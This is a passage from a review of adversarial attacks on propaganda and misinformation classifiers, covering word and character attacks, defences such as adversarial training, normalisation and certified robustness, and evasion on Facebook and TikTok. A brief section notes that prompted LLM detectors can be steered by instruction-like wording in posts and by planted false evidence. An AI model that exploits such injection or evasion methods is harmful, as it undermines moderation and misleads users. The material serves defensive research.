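AdSent first uses a language model to rewrite each article in a neutral tone. A Llama 3.1 model, fine-tuned on training articles rewritten the same way, then classifies the article as real or fake. The detector therefore always receives neutral text, whatever tone the author chose.

AdSent scored 87.8 on neutral PolitiFact articles, just 2 points below its score on the original articles. The same Llama model with only a prompt scored 59.3 on the neutral articles. On Wu and colleagues' restyled versions of PolitiFact, AdSent scored between 84 and 88, while SheepDog scored between 80 and 82.

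The PolitiFact test set has only 90 articles, so AdSent's lead over SheepDog on the neutral versions amounts to four articles. Its lead on GossipCop is much more reliable because that test set has 1,584 articles. The cause of the improvement is less certain. AdSent is a far larger model than SheepDog, and the comparison does not include a Llama model fine-tuned on the unaltered articles, which would show how much of the gain comes from neutral text and how much from ordinary fine-tuning.

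An expert compared 30 rewritten PolitiFact articles with their originals, ten for each tone. All ten neutral versions preserved the facts, but only seven of the ten negative ones did, mostly because the model had altered quotations. Some of the real articles that were made negative in the first test may therefore have become partly false, and a detector would have had good reason to flag those.

### Large language models as detectors

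The prompted models in the 2026 study are not a safer choice, even though reversing the tone lowered their scores by only 4 to 5 points, far less than it lowered RoBERTa's. On GossipCop, both scored close to or below chance on the unaltered articles, so they had little accuracy to lose. On PolitiFact, SheepDog did better under attack than either prompted model did on the original text.

Fine-tuning a large model does not guarantee robustness either. In the TREPAT tests, the two Gemma models were not consistently harder to fool than BERT, which agrees with the BODEGA results for simpler attacks. AdSent is the most encouraging case, but Tahmasebi and colleagues tested it only on news articles and only against rewriting done without feedback from the detector. An attacker who uses AdSent's output to revise each version might do better.

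Wei and colleagues describe further weaknesses of detectors built on language models. A prompted model receives its instructions and the post in the same stream of text, so it can treat wording in the post as an instruction. BERT-type classifiers do not follow instructions, so they lack this weakness. Language models can also favour fluent, coherent arguments over correct ones, which helps false claims that another language model has polished. Attackers can plant false documents to mislead systems that search for evidence before deciding.

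The survey includes far fewer studies of language models as targets than as tools for attackers or defenders, though studies of them as targets have recently increased. The newest prompted detectors in the rewriting tests described here were Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, both from 2024 and with no more than 8 billion parameters, so these results are a poor guide to the much stronger models now available. The prompted models also judged whole news articles, which give a model more context for recovering the meaning than a short post does.

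Wei and colleagues also criticise many attack studies for conditions that favour the attacker, such as unlimited queries and repeated feedback from the target. They call for tests in which the attacker has few attempts and little information. Such a test of a prompted propaganda detector would need to show the attacker only the detector's decision, limit the attempts as TREPAT does, and have people check that each rewritten post is still propaganda.

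## Defences and what they achieve in tests

A useful defence keeps a classifier's decision stable when someone alters a post, without making it less accurate on unaltered posts. Most defences change how the classifier is trained or process posts before classification. Others limit what an attacker can learn about the classifier, or add account information, which does not change when a post is reworded.

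### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers attack their own classifier, add the altered texts to the training data with their correct labels, and train it again. The most detailed example in propaganda detection is the hardened RoBERTa from the 2024 competition. Przybyła and colleagues first fine-tuned it on each task's ordinary training data. They then altered the training texts with BERT-ATTACK, which replaces words, and trained the model for another round on the originals and the altered texts that had fooled it. The competing teams first saw this classifier a week before the submission deadline.

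The table shows flip rates for the unhardened BERT and the hardened RoBERTa.

| Attack | Propaganda: BERT | Hardened RoBERTa | COVID-19 tweets: BERT | Hardened RoBERTa | Rumours: BERT | Hardened RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK (used in training) | 70% | 32% | 74% | 68% | 44% | 41% |
| DeepWordBug | 36% | 17% | 39% | 28% | 23% | 18% |
| SINAI | 43% | 31% | 47% | 18% | 14% | 10% |
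| MMU_NLP | 47% | 40% | 82% | 76% | 37% | 35% |
| TurQUaz | 68% | 26% | 96% | 75% | 38% | 28% |
| Palöri | 97% | 54% | 96% | 99% | 45% | 47% |
| OpenFact (winner) | 97% | 93% | 91% | 99% | 78% | 71% |
| TextTrojaners | 99% | 97% | 98% | 100% | 80% | 87% |

On propaganda, the known attack flipped fewer than half as many sentences as before, but OpenFact still flipped 93 per cent. On COVID-19 tweets, even the known attack's flip rate fell by only six percentage points. The small training set for that task may be part of the reason, but not all of it, because fact-checking had over 170,000 training texts and BERT-ATTACK's flip rate there rose slightly, from 77 to 79 per cent.

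The competition did not include a RoBERTa trained only on unaltered texts, so the gain cannot be credited to adversarial training alone. RoBERTa has better pretraining than BERT and splits unusual characters into tokens differently. These differences could explain why several character-based attacks also became much less effective, although the adversarial training used only word replacements.

The flip rates also don't show the full benefit of hardening the model. TextTrojaners still flipped nearly every propaganda sentence, but needed about 10,300 queries per sentence, up from 4,100. The team's changes were also cruder and probably spoiled the message more often, as the computer-rated similarity of meaning fell from 0.71 to 0.55.

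*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested BERT on rumour tweets from PHEME with and without adversarial training, so differences between models do not affect the comparison. Among tweets that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack, the training lowered the flip rates of four attacks by only 4 to 12 percentage points.

Training a model on altered texts protects it against some kinds of change more than others. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tests models that score texts, for example to rank search results. Training on swapped words helped against other kinds of swap but not reliably against inserted content, and training on paraphrases gave weak and inconsistent gains. SheepDog was more successful with restyled news articles, but its training also forced the model to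 give every version of an article the same output.

The effect of defences on accuracy for unaltered text varies just as much. In the February 2026 study, adversarial training often improved performance on unaltered text as well. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025), adding altered comments to the training data of toxicity classifiers lowered accuracy on unaltered comments from one dataset by 6 percentage points for BERT and 11 for RoBERTa. Switching off two of BERT's internal components worked better on that dataset, raising accuracy on altered comments from 0 to 66 per cent while lowering accuracy on unaltered ones by only 0.2 points. On a second dataset, training on altered comments worked best. A platform would therefore have to test each method on its own posts. Because propaganda is rare, a loss of six points could be serious.

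### Converting characters to a standard form

Look-alike characters are easier to defend against because software can often undo the change. Computers store each character as a number defined by Unicode, an international standard. *Data interference* (2025) explains that Unicode has standard procedures, called normalisation forms, for merging different encodings of the same character, such as an accented letter stored as one symbol or two. These procedures do not merge a Latin letter with a similar Cyrillic one, because Unicode treats them as different characters, so developers also need a separate table of look-alikes.

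*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), an October 2026 paper on detecting AI-written text, uses a typical sequence:

1. Replace look-alikes with the letters they imitate.
2. Convert curly quotation marks, long dashes and similar variants to plain ones.
3. Remove accents.
4. Delete invisible characters.
5. Reduce several spaces in a row to one.

One defence cleans texts before the model classifies them. The developers first cleaned the training texts too, but later stopped because some contained altered characters from which the model could learn. Cleaning only the incoming texts was effective.

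*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), also about AI-written text, tests such cleaning with a table of 47 character pairs, the removal of invisible characters and Unicode normalisation. Together these restored about 97 per cent of documents exactly, and the detectors worked again. When an attack had also swapped words, the cleaning recovered between 16 and 91 per cent of the lost performance.

Unicode's full list of confusable characters worked worse than the short table. It removed 98 per cent of the substituted characters, compared with 62 per cent for the short table, but it did not restore detection. It also made four of nine detectors wrongly flag more human writers, while the short table caused no such errors. The full list maps several characters to the same letter, so it can turn a disguised capital I into a different character.

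These results should carry over to propaganda, at least where cleaning restores the original text exactly, because any classifier then repeats its original decision. Cleaning might have prevented much of SINAI's success in the 2024 competition, where it used only look-alike characters. It would be less effective against TurQUaz, which also split words with spaces. Reducing several spaces to one does not rejoin "trai tors", so that needs a spelling corrector, which may also wrongly change names and slang.

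On multilingual platforms, replacing every Cyrillic look-alike with a Latin letter would garble posts in Russian. One solution is to convert look-alikes only in words that mix alphabets. Removing every invisible character would also damage Persian text, which uses one inside ordinary words.

### Rewording a post before classifying it

Many attacks depend on one exact wording, so another rewording may undo them. Chai and colleagues have a Llama model write several versions of each post with the same meaning. They chose Llama because many advanced models refuse to process harmful text. A classifier scores the post and its versions, and the system averages the scores:

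Average score = (p₀ + p₁ + … + p_N) / (N + 1)

Here p₀ is the score of the post as submitted and N is the number of rewordings. Suppose an attacker has lowered the Norland post's propaganda score to 0.40, but four rewordings score 0.75, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.85. The average of all five scores is 0.70, so the system still flags the post.

The table compares this method with others on the PHEME tweets. It gives the share of correctly labelled tweets that each attack flipped.

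| Defence | Characters changed | Words replaced | Sentences rewritten (TREPAT) | Several kinds of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BERT) | 57% | 58% | 44% | 75% |
| Adversarial training | 51% | 49% | 40% | 63% |
| Averaging over random synonyms | 47% | 47% | 45% | 61% |
| Detecting and restoring altered words | 32% | 30% | 34% | 41% |
| Language model repairs the text | 19% | 21% | 20% | 35% |
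| Averaging over rewordings, BERT | 16% | 16% | 23% | 32% |
| Averaging over rewordings, five classifiers | 12% | 15% | 15% | 20% |

Both methods that use a language model far outperformed adversarial training. Five classifiers did better than one because an altered tweet has to mislead several at once. The complete system also learns how much weight to give each score. Its flip rate was 11 per cent for attacks used in its training and 13 per cent for a new one, so it relied little on having seen the attack before.

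The defence takes considerable extra computing, since every post needs several rewordings and each model must classify every version. The tests also used general attacks that were not designed to survive rewording. An attacker who knew about the defence could look for changes that do survive it.

Rewording by the language model can also soften insults and slogans, which removes evidence the classifier needs to detect propaganda. AdSent's neutral versions would do the same. Tests on rumours cannot reveal this drawback.

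### Detecting tampered text

Tamper detectors look for signs that someone has altered a text to fool a classifier. Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, assumes a platform where a classifier screens every post, a tamper detector checks those that pass, and a moderator reads whatever the detector flags. He tested three designs:

- **WDR** removes one word at a time and records how the classifier's output changes. A second program learns the pattern of changes typical of altered texts.
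- **FGWS** replaces rare words with common synonyms and raises an alarm if the classifier's score then drops noticeably, because attacks often insert rare words.
- **UAPAD** adds a fixed disturbance to the classifier's input. Altered texts tend to lie close to the decision threshold, so their label changes more easily.

In tests with equal numbers of altered and untouched texts, the detectors were right 89 to 94 per cent of the time for news items and 56 to 91 per cent for film reviews. Rusert's figures imply that the detectors wrongly flagged roughly 10 to 20 per cent of untouched news items. On a platform where almost nobody tampers with posts, that rate would send at least 10,000 of every 100,000 harmless posts to moderators.

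#### Making the detector look unreliable

Rusert's RedHerring attack is designed to make moderators distrust the tamper detector. It adds words that trigger the detector, but the classifier still labels the text correctly. A moderator then sees a warning about an attack that seems to have had no effect, and may start to ignore such warnings.

Across datasets, the detectors' average accuracy fell by 20 to 71 percentage points, while the classifiers' accuracy stayed the same or rose. The loss of trust in the detectors is the more important result, because this accuracy measure counts every alarm as an error even though the texts had been altered. Three people judged 40 texts of each kind, and their majority agreed with the detector on 87 per cent of untouched texts, 67 per cent of conventionally attacked texts and only 41 per cent of RedHerring texts. The three judges agreed modestly with each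 other (kappa 0.31).

Short texts were more vulnerable. Detector accuracy fell by an average of 56 points on one set of film reviews with about 21 words each, compared with 37 points on news items twice as long. Tweets are about as short as those reviews, though Rusert did not test any. RedHerring needs numerical scores from both the classifier and the detector, and a platform would not normally reveal those scores.

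Retraining one of the detectors on RedHerring texts raised its accuracy on new texts of this kind by only 5 to 9 points, to at most 16 per cent. A simpler remedy, which ignores the detector's alarm when the classifier is very confident, worked better. It works because conventional attacks usually leave the classifier unsure. For FGWS on news, it raised accuracy on RedHerring texts from 35 to 83 per cent but lowered accuracy on conventional attacks from 97 to 89 per cent. An attack that made the classifier very confident in a wrong answer would escape this check.

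### Guarantees for small changes

All these results depend on which attacks the researchers tried. Certified robustness instead gives a mathematical guarantee against every possible change up to a certain size. For a classifier f and a text x, the guarantee is:

f(x′) = f(x) for every text x′ that differs from x by at most r edits

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word, and r is called the certified radius. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, obtain the guarantee by randomly deleting most of the words in a text, classifying what remains, and repeating this thousands of times. The final label is the one that wins most often:

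f(x) = the class y with the largest p_y(x)

p_y(x) = the probability that a randomly shortened copy of x gets label y

Suppose the program deletes each word with a probability of 90 per cent, and an attacker replaces one word. In 90 per cent of the copies that word is gone, so the original and altered texts leave exactly the same remainder. The attack can influence only the other 10 per cent. For r replaced words, the winning class therefore keeps at least this probability:

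p(x′) ≥ p(x) − (1 − 0.9^r)

With two classes, the label is safe as long as the original probability minus the possible loss stays above 0.5. The original probability must therefore be above 0.60 if one word is replaced and above 0.91 if five are. With seven replaced words, the possible loss is 0.52, so no original probability is high enough.

Huang and colleagues extend this limit by deleting a larger share of long texts. They tested the method on LUN, whose news articles average 270 words. The main version had an average certified radius of 5.7 words and an accuracy of 97.9 per cent, compared with 99.2 per cent for an ordinary RoBERTa. A version tuned for larger radii reached 10.7 words with an accuracy of 95.1 per cent. The guarantees therefore cover changes to about 2 to 4 per cent of an article's words. Each holds with 95 per cent confidence because the probabilities are estimates. Each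 article required 5,000 classifications, which took two to three seconds on a powerful data-centre processor.

Posts are much harder to protect, because deleting 90 per cent of a 25-word tweet leaves two or three words. Even on restaurant and business reviews averaging 134 words, the main version's accuracy at predicting one of five ratings fell from 69 to 57 per cent, and its average radius was about one word. LUN is also an easy case because its labels follow the outlet, and a few scattered words may be enough to recognise an outlet's style.

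A guarantee against single-character changes takes less computation but is even narrower. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presents a method that runs the classifier only once per text. On a news-topic dataset, the model classified 39 per cent of texts correctly with a guarantee that no single-character change would alter the result. When two characters could change, the figure fell to 14 per cent. *CluCERT* (2025) applies the random-copy method to large language models, replacing words with similar ones instead of deleting them.

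Even a small radius is somewhat useful, since over a third of BeamAttack's successful changes replaced a single word. But rewriting a sentence as TREPAT does easily takes more than five edits. The guarantee is also only that edits within the radius won't change the label. It applies even when the label is wrong, or when an edit such as inserting "not" perhaps should change it.

### Limiting queries and hiding scores

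The organisers of the 2024 competition recommend limiting access to the classifier as the first defence. This does not reduce ordinary accuracy, because the classifier stays the same. In the TREPAT experiments, limits of 50 queries made older attacks much less effective. Hiding the classifier's scores would remove the guidance that most attack programs rely on.

Query limits and adversarial training could reinforce each other. Palöri's attack needed 65 queries per propaganda sentence against BERT but 482 against the adversarially trained RoBERTa, where it also changed the classifier's verdict on far fewer sentences. A limit of 50 queries per sentence might have stopped many of the attacks that still succeeded against RoBERTa, but this is a guess because the competition set no limit.

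An attacker can avoid a limit on attempts by using many accounts or by practising on a similar public model. To stop the use of many accounts, a platform has to recognise near-identical posts from different accounts. Neither a limit nor hidden scores help against a post that gets through on the first try, or against someone who writes in a calmer style. Hiding the reasons for a decision also makes it harder for honest users to appeal against a wrongful removal.

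### Signals outside the text

Rewording a post does not change the account's history, the timing of its posts or its patterns of sharing, so a platform can still use these as evidence. In tests by Tian and Rizoiu, IOHunter, which uses links between accounts as well as text, performed far better on new actors than BERT, which used text alone.

Hristakieva and colleagues show how such signals can supplement a propaganda classifier. They used 11 million tweets about the 2019 British election and concentrated on the 10,782 users who retweeted most. Their program measured coordination in four steps:

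1. It listed the tweets that each user had retweeted, giving less weight to viral ones that many people share anyway.
2. It calculated how similar each pair of users' lists were, and linked users whose similarity was statistically unusual.
3. It grouped closely linked users into communities.
4. It removed the weakest links first, then stronger and stronger ones. The longer a user stayed connected, the higher that user's coordination score, from 0 to 1.

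The researchers then compared these scores with propaganda scores for the users' tweets and the articles they shared. Neither score is sufficient alone, because fans and activists coordinate openly for harmless reasons, and people acting alone also use propaganda techniques. Coordination suggests that a group shares an intention, and the propaganda score gives some idea of what that intention is.

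Together, the scores distinguished a group of women's rights activists from a tightly coordinated political community that spread propaganda. This demonstration covers one election and does not provide a detection rate, because nobody had independently established which communities were harmful. The researchers compared their findings with bot scores and account suspensions, but accounts can be suspended for many reasons. The propaganda classifier's error rate on tweets is also unknown.

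#### Can attackers manipulate these signals too?

Attackers can manipulate the comments, shares and account activity that detectors use. Malcom, an early attack, used misleading comments. Wei and colleagues list later attacks that create false shares and other interactions, make automated accounts look more human, or train bots to choose when to act so they avoid being caught. Others plant misleading examples in the data that a detector uses to learn how information spreads.

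The July 2026 survey covers methods that recognise injected comments and methods that treat links between users as possibly false. It found no defence aimed specifically at coordinated campaigns that adapt over time, disguised account identities, attacks that reuse real people's comments, or poisoned data on how posts spread. A method designed for isolated false links usually fails against a long campaign.

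Still, hiding coordination is probably harder for a campaign than changing a word. Its accounts would have to share different posts at different times to lower their similarity scores, and would lose some of the amplification they were created for. Old accounts with a believable history also take time to build or money to buy. That protection depends on the platform seeing many accounts at once. A new account's first post has no history to check, so the platform still has to judge that post mostly by its text.

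## What is known from live platforms

Researchers tested the attacks and defences described so far on their own classifiers. Evidence about live platforms comes from company publications, outside audits and news reports. Users do get past automated moderation with small edits, but most recorded cases involve copied images or banned words, and few provide evidence about the text classifiers that researchers attack.

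### What platforms automate

Facebook said in 2020 that it used classifiers to pick out new posts that might contain false claims and send them to independent fact-checkers. Once a fact-checker had rated a claim false, matching programs searched for copies of it.

For images, the search relied on SimSearchNet, a model described in Meta's *Using AI to detect COVID-19 misinformation and exploitative content* (2020). The model turned each picture into a compact list of numbers and compared it with the lists for pictures that fact-checkers had already debunked. If two lists were close enough, the system treated the pictures as copies and labelled the new one. The model ran on every image that users uploaded to Facebook and Instagram, making billions of checks a day. In April 2020, Facebook used about 7,500 fact-checking articles to label about 50 million posts on COVID-19, an average of nearly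 6,700 labels per article.

Facebook was more cautious with reworded claims. According to Meta's *Here's how we're using AI to help detect misinformation* (2020), a separate system looked for posts that made a debunked claim in other words, such as "face coverings are not safe" for "masks are dangerous". It sent these posts to fact-checkers instead of labeling them, because a small change can turn a false statement into a true one. Many word-based attacks in the 2024 competition failed for the same reason.

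Copy matching and propaganda classifiers have different weaknesses. Copy matching needs a known original, so it cannot find a new false claim, and it does not use tone or style. Laboratory flip rates for classifiers therefore do not indicate how often copy matching would miss an edited copy.

### Labels on the wrong posts

In June 2020, Twitter was automating labels that linked to information about COVID-19, mainly to counter the false theory that 5G mobile networks were connected to the disease. Users found that any tweet with the words "frequency" and "oxygen" got a label, according to Fox Business' *Twitter apologizes for adding coronavirus fact-check labels to tweets that weren't misleading*, and some turned this into a game. Twitter apologised. It said in a statement quoted by Digital Trends that it was "building new automated capabilities" and aimed to show fewer labels as they became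 more precise, but it did not give an error rate.

TikTok seems to have used an even simpler rule. Ling, Gummadi and Zannettou (2022), in *Learn the Facts About COVID-19*, concluded that a video's hashtag probably triggered the warning label, whatever the video showed. TikTok had labelled 46 per cent of the more than 41,000 videos they collected with pandemic-related hashtags, including 99 per cent of those with "#coronavirus" but only 10 per cent of those with "#mask".

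Ling and colleagues then watched 222 videos about COVID-19. Of these, 37.3 per cent were harmless but had a label, and 7.7 per cent contained misinformation or other harmful content but had none. The most common labels only invited viewers to learn more about vaccines or the disease, so the first figure is not quite a false-alarm rate. But viewers have little reason to read labels that appear on everything. They also found labels on 33 of 143 English videos that had nothing to do with COVID-19. A poster could probably have avoided a label by leaving out the hashtag.

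Twitter labelled about 300,000 tweets about the 2020 US election, or 0.2 per cent of all tweets on the subject. *I Won the Election!* (2021) describes unlabelled videos that made the same claims as labelled tweets, and similar gaps between languages. It also found one wrong label that was probably applied automatically.

In *LAMBRETTA*, Paudel, Blackburn and colleagues (2022) estimated how much Twitter's labelling had missed. Their program extracted the claims from tweets that Twitter had labelled, picked the keywords that best identified each claim, and searched for other tweets containing them. It flagged more than 20 times as many tweets as Twitter had. When the researchers checked samples by hand, they found 3.93 per cent false positives and 18.81 per cent false negatives. The factor of 20 overstates how much false content Twitter missed, because the program also flags tweets that debunk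 or mock a claim, and Twitter may have left some of those unlabelled on purpose.

### What "automated" means in company figures

Recent company figures sound much better, but most do not measure how well a platform detects disinformation. TikTok publishes the most specific ones:

| Period and region | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2025, worldwide | More than 98% of violating videos removed "proactively" | Rules on integrity and authenticity |
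| July to December 2025, EU | 93.8% of violating content dealt with without human review | All rules |
| July to December 2025, EU | 97.6% of automated decisions confirmed as correct | All rules |
| January to June 2026, EU | 94.1% of about 104 million removals automated | All rules |

The first row comes from TikTok's *Report March 2026* (2026), which the company submitted under the EU's disinformation code. "Proactively" means before anyone reported the video, so the term also covers videos that a moderator found. The rules on integrity and authenticity cover misinformation and fake engagement, and software can detect fake engagement from account activity without assessing any claim.

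The percentage also excludes the videos TikTok missed. If users post 1,000 videos that break the rules, and TikTok removes 100 of them, 98 before a user reports them, it could report a rate of 98 per cent although 900 are still online. *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* summarises an independent study that weighted posts by how many people saw them. TikTok had the highest share of misinformation of the platforms studied, rising from about 20 to 25 per cent between the two rounds. This is compatible with a high reported rate, and the researchers' definition of misinformation may also be wider than TikTok's rules.

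The 97.6 per cent is closer to a precision figure, but Social Media Today reports that the main reasons for removal were regulated goods and sensitive or mature themes. A classifier can recognise a cigarette advertisement more easily than a misleading argument. Propaganda is also much rarer, so precision for propaganda could be far lower without visibly changing the overall figure.

An accuracy of 97.6 per cent still leaves many wrongful removals. Figures for the first half of 2026 from Shopifreaks (2026), an e-commerce news site, imply that TikTok made about 98 million automated removals. If 2.4 per cent were wrong, as in the previous half-year, TikTok would have wrongly removed about 2.3 million uploads in six months. Over the same period, it had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

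#### The EU's database of decisions

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, was meant to make such figures easier to check. According to the European Commission, companies must publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. Platforms must also send a record of each moderation decision, called a statement of reasons, to a public database.

*When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), an audit of moderation during an election, explains that each moderation record has separate fields for automated detection and automated decision. If a classifier finds a post and a moderator removes it, the detection is automated but the decision is not. Reports that give a single percentage for "automation" can hide this difference.

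The database omits the posts to protect privacy. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) points out that the category a platform selects is therefore the main clue to which rule it enforced. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which checks what an outsider can reconstruct from the format, similarly finds that a record shows whether a decision was automated but not whether it was right. Researchers can count removals in the database but cannot calculate precision or run their own classifier on the same posts.

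### Edited copies that escaped Facebook's labels

Avaaz, an international campaign group, has published the best-known counts of evasion on a live platform. For *How Facebook's AI is failing American voters ahead of Election Day* (2020), Avaaz examined 1,776 posts with claims that Facebook's fact-checking partners had debunked. Of these, 738 (42 per cent) had no label, and Avaaz estimated that people had viewed them 142 million times.

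The edits were as simple as cropping a picture, changing its background or font, or typing out a meme's text as an ordinary post. KPBS's *Tiny Changes Let False Claims About COVID-19, Voting Evade Facebook Fact Checks* (2020) gives the example of a meme that falsely claimed postal ballots needed two stamps. Facebook had labelled one version "partly false", but users shared an unlabelled version 20,000 times.

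Facebook replied that the findings "don't accurately reflect the actions we've taken". It said it had penalised most of the pages and groups Avaaz identified, for example by showing their posts to fewer people, and had labelled more than 150 million pieces of content between March and September. Facebook can reduce a page's reach without labelling its posts, so Avaaz's count does not cover everything Facebook did. But about six days after Avaaz sent Facebook the 738 posts, 93 per cent were still online without a label. Avaaz had already identified these posts for Facebook, so failed detection cannot be the only explanation. Facebook may have disagreed that they broke its rules, or been slow to review them.

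Avaaz's other counts give very different rates:

| Source | Posts | No fact-check label |
|---|---|---|
| Avaaz, April 2020 | Debunked posts on COVID-19 in English | 29% |
| Avaaz, April 2020 | The same in other languages | 51% |
| Avaaz, October 2020 | 1,776 posts with debunked claims | 42% |
| Avaaz, before the January 2021 Georgia runoff | 204 posts with 12 debunked claims | 60% |
| Avaaz, on the 2020 US election | The 100 most popular false or misleading stories | 24% |
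| Avaaz, April 2021 | 51 copies and variants of debunked claims on COVID-19 | 63% |

The Georgia figure comes from a CNN report quoted by Election Law Blog. Half of those unlabelled posts had a general notice about the election. None of the rates applies to Facebook as a whole, because Avaaz's staff searched for posts with known false claims rather than drawing a random sample. Avaaz also had an interest in the result, as a campaign group that wanted stricter moderation.

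A very small journalistic check had a similar result. Columbia Journalism Review found 23 copies of one meme on Facebook, only two of which had a fact-check. The copies differed mainly in a white border and a line crediting a Reddit forum.

#### Were the edits meant to evade detection?

Copies of a debunked post can go unlabelled without anyone trying to avoid a label. Avaaz's *Left Behind* (2021) covers 135 debunked posts in five languages. Avaaz found twelve exact copies ("clones") and slightly changed copies ("variants") of a Spanish post claiming that masks cause cancer, and Facebook had labelled only one. People who shared such posts often said they had found them elsewhere, and may not have known that the claim was false. Many variants probably arise because someone takes a screenshot, crops it for a phone or translates the text. One false story, that Kamala Harris had faked her vaccination,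 circulated in English, Portuguese, French, Italian and German.

Other pages do seem to evade detection deliberately. Avaaz identified 119 pages that had posted misinformation at least three times within a year, and 46 of them had shared unlabelled versions of debunked posts. Avaaz's campaign director told NPR, the US public radio network, that such pages take a viral falsehood and edit it to get around Facebook's system. This is plausible, but we can't tell from a count of posts why someone changed a background.

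Slow labelling also lets these posts spread. In the 2021 study, Avaaz could measure the delay for 26 posts, and Facebook took an average of 28 days after publication to label or remove them. By then, most people who were going to see a post had probably seen it, whether or not anyone had edited it.

### Altered spelling in posts about vaccines

Evasion is much more clearly deliberate when people disguise words. *People are using coded language to avoid social media moderation* (Steinberg, 2021) reported that opponents of COVID-19 vaccines wrote "vachscene" for "vaccine", replaced letters with symbols, or used a unicorn emoji instead of the word. Some anti-vaccination Facebook groups called themselves "Dance Party" or "Dinner Party".

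One Instagram user wrote in a caption that they wanted to see whether a "horrific misspelling" would stop the platform's information sticker from appearing. Eight days later there was still no sticker. The user was in effect querying a live system and could see only its decision. A single post proves little, since the sticker might have been missing for another reason, and the post made no claim that a fact-checker could rate.

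The platforms caught some disguised posts. Facebook put a "partly false" label on one that misspelt the brand name of Pfizer's vaccine. Twitter told Steinberg that its automated systems looked for coded language. After she mentioned a spelling of "COVID" that used a zero, it said it was adding that spelling. Facebook described the codes as a sign that its enforcement was working, because people only try to get around rules that affect them. That may be true, but the use of codes does not show how often people succeed in getting around the rules.

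These edits resemble the character changes tested in the laboratory, with two differences. The users were probably trying to avoid a list of words or an automatic sticker, which is easier than changing the decision of a classifier that scores the whole post. They also chose codes their audience could read. Software can convert a zero back to an "o", but it needs context to recognise that a unicorn means a vaccine.

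Rachel Moran, who studies COVID-19 misinformation at the University of Washington, told Steinberg that cryptic codes may limit how far a post spreads, because outsiders do not understand them. The codes can also strengthen the sense of community among people who do. Repeated use gives the platform time to learn a code, so groups have to keep inventing new ones.

Users also learn from each other. *'Just a little hack'* (Gillett, Gray and Valdovinos Kaye, 2024) analysed YouTube videos and Reddit threads in which Facebook users discussed ways around moderation. If hundreds of people each try one spelling and share the result, they can learn about a filter even if the platform limits queries per account.

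### Influence operations and language models

Organised campaigns have more money and time than most individual users. *Online Influence Campaigns* (Musulan, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reviews how governments, parties, private companies and other groups run these campaigns, often through networks of fake accounts and news sites. It concludes that language models have made human-looking text much cheaper to produce.

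In June 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to mass-produce short comments about Philippine politics for TikTok and Facebook. Varied wording makes it harder for a platform to recognise such comments as copies, but a campaign may want many versions simply to make a few operators look like a crowd.

In the laboratory attacks, a program uses the classifier's responses to choose each new version of the text. There is no documented use of this method in the Facebook or vaccine cases. Przybyła and Saggion (2023), in *ERINIA*, present it as something that people who spread misinformation are likely to try. They give the hypothetical example of someone rephrasing a rumour about radioactive dust to get it past a filter.

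Campaigns may have little need for such a program. Someone with a language model can write 50 versions of a post, publish them all from different accounts and accept that the platform will remove some. This requires no access to scores and no skill in machine learning. Musulan and colleagues also note that campaigns adapt when investigators disclose how they found them, which gives platforms a reason to keep technical details out of public reports.

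### Why successful evasion is rarely recorded

Posts that get past every filter are rarely recorded as evasions. The EU database records only decisions to act against content, and company reports count removals, so neither captures posts that the platform never flagged. Outsiders usually search for known claims or phrases, so they may also miss wording unusual enough to escape the platform. The published cases are therefore mostly crude edits that people could recognise.

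The share of attempts that succeed is even harder to estimate. Outside observers see the version that stayed online but not the earlier ones the platform blocked. A platform could find these attempts by searching its logs for accounts that submit slightly different texts until one remains visible. It would also need people to read a large random sample of unflagged posts to estimate how much propaganda its filters miss.

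Outside researchers seldom get the data for either test. X's restrictions on data access contributed to its December 2025 fine. In October 2025, the European Commission took the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had also failed to give researchers adequate access, as Bellissens (2025) reports in *European Commission preliminarily finds Meta and TikTok are failing*. These obligations concern public data, such as posts and share counts, so even full compliance would not reveal blocked drafts or classifier scores.

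### Changes in policy since 2025

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, a system that X already used. Users write notes that add context to a post, and a note becomes public only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. In July 2025, X began a trial that let AI programs write notes too, while people continued to rate the notes.

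Meta's automated matching system detects copies of posts that have already been debunked. Without paid fact-checkers rating claims in the US, it loses its main source of debunked posts there. Community Notes could take over that role, but only for claims on which enough raters agree, and agreement is less likely on political propaganda because it is designed to divide people.

Meta still used fact-checkers' ratings in Europe in the second half of 2025. According to its EU report for that period, Meta bars advertisements with content that third-party fact-checkers have rated false, altered or partly false, among other ratings. In the same period, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, agreed to advise the company on expanding Community Notes to other countries, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*.

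EU rules have become stricter over the same period. On 1 July 2025, the voluntary code on disinformation became a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act. The European Commission now calls it a "significant and meaningful benchmark" for whether large platforms that signed it comply with the act. The code does not require platforms to remove every false post, and a company can choose which commitments to sign. TikTok, for example, did not sign up to the code's first measure on advertising.

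Tech Policy Press reports that the US government has attacked the DSA as a tool of censorship and denounced the fine against X, and that platforms have loosened their rules on misinformation in line with the Trump administration's demands. The largest platforms therefore face pressure in their home country to moderate less, while they have a legal duty in Europe to manage the risks of disinformation.

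### Lawful speech and unchecked harm

One objection to automated removal is that a classifier that responds to wording can also remove posts by people who quote, mock or refute propaganda and false claims, which are themselves often legal. Those users depend on appeals, but the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta's system for challenging moderation decisions did not meet the DSA's requirements, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

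Fear of removal can also change what people write. *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms* discusses harm reduction, which includes advice on making drug use less dangerous. People who share this advice may use coded language to avoid keyword filters, which can make the advice unclear or hard to find. A platform that treats disguised spelling as proof of bad intent would punish these people along with propagandists.

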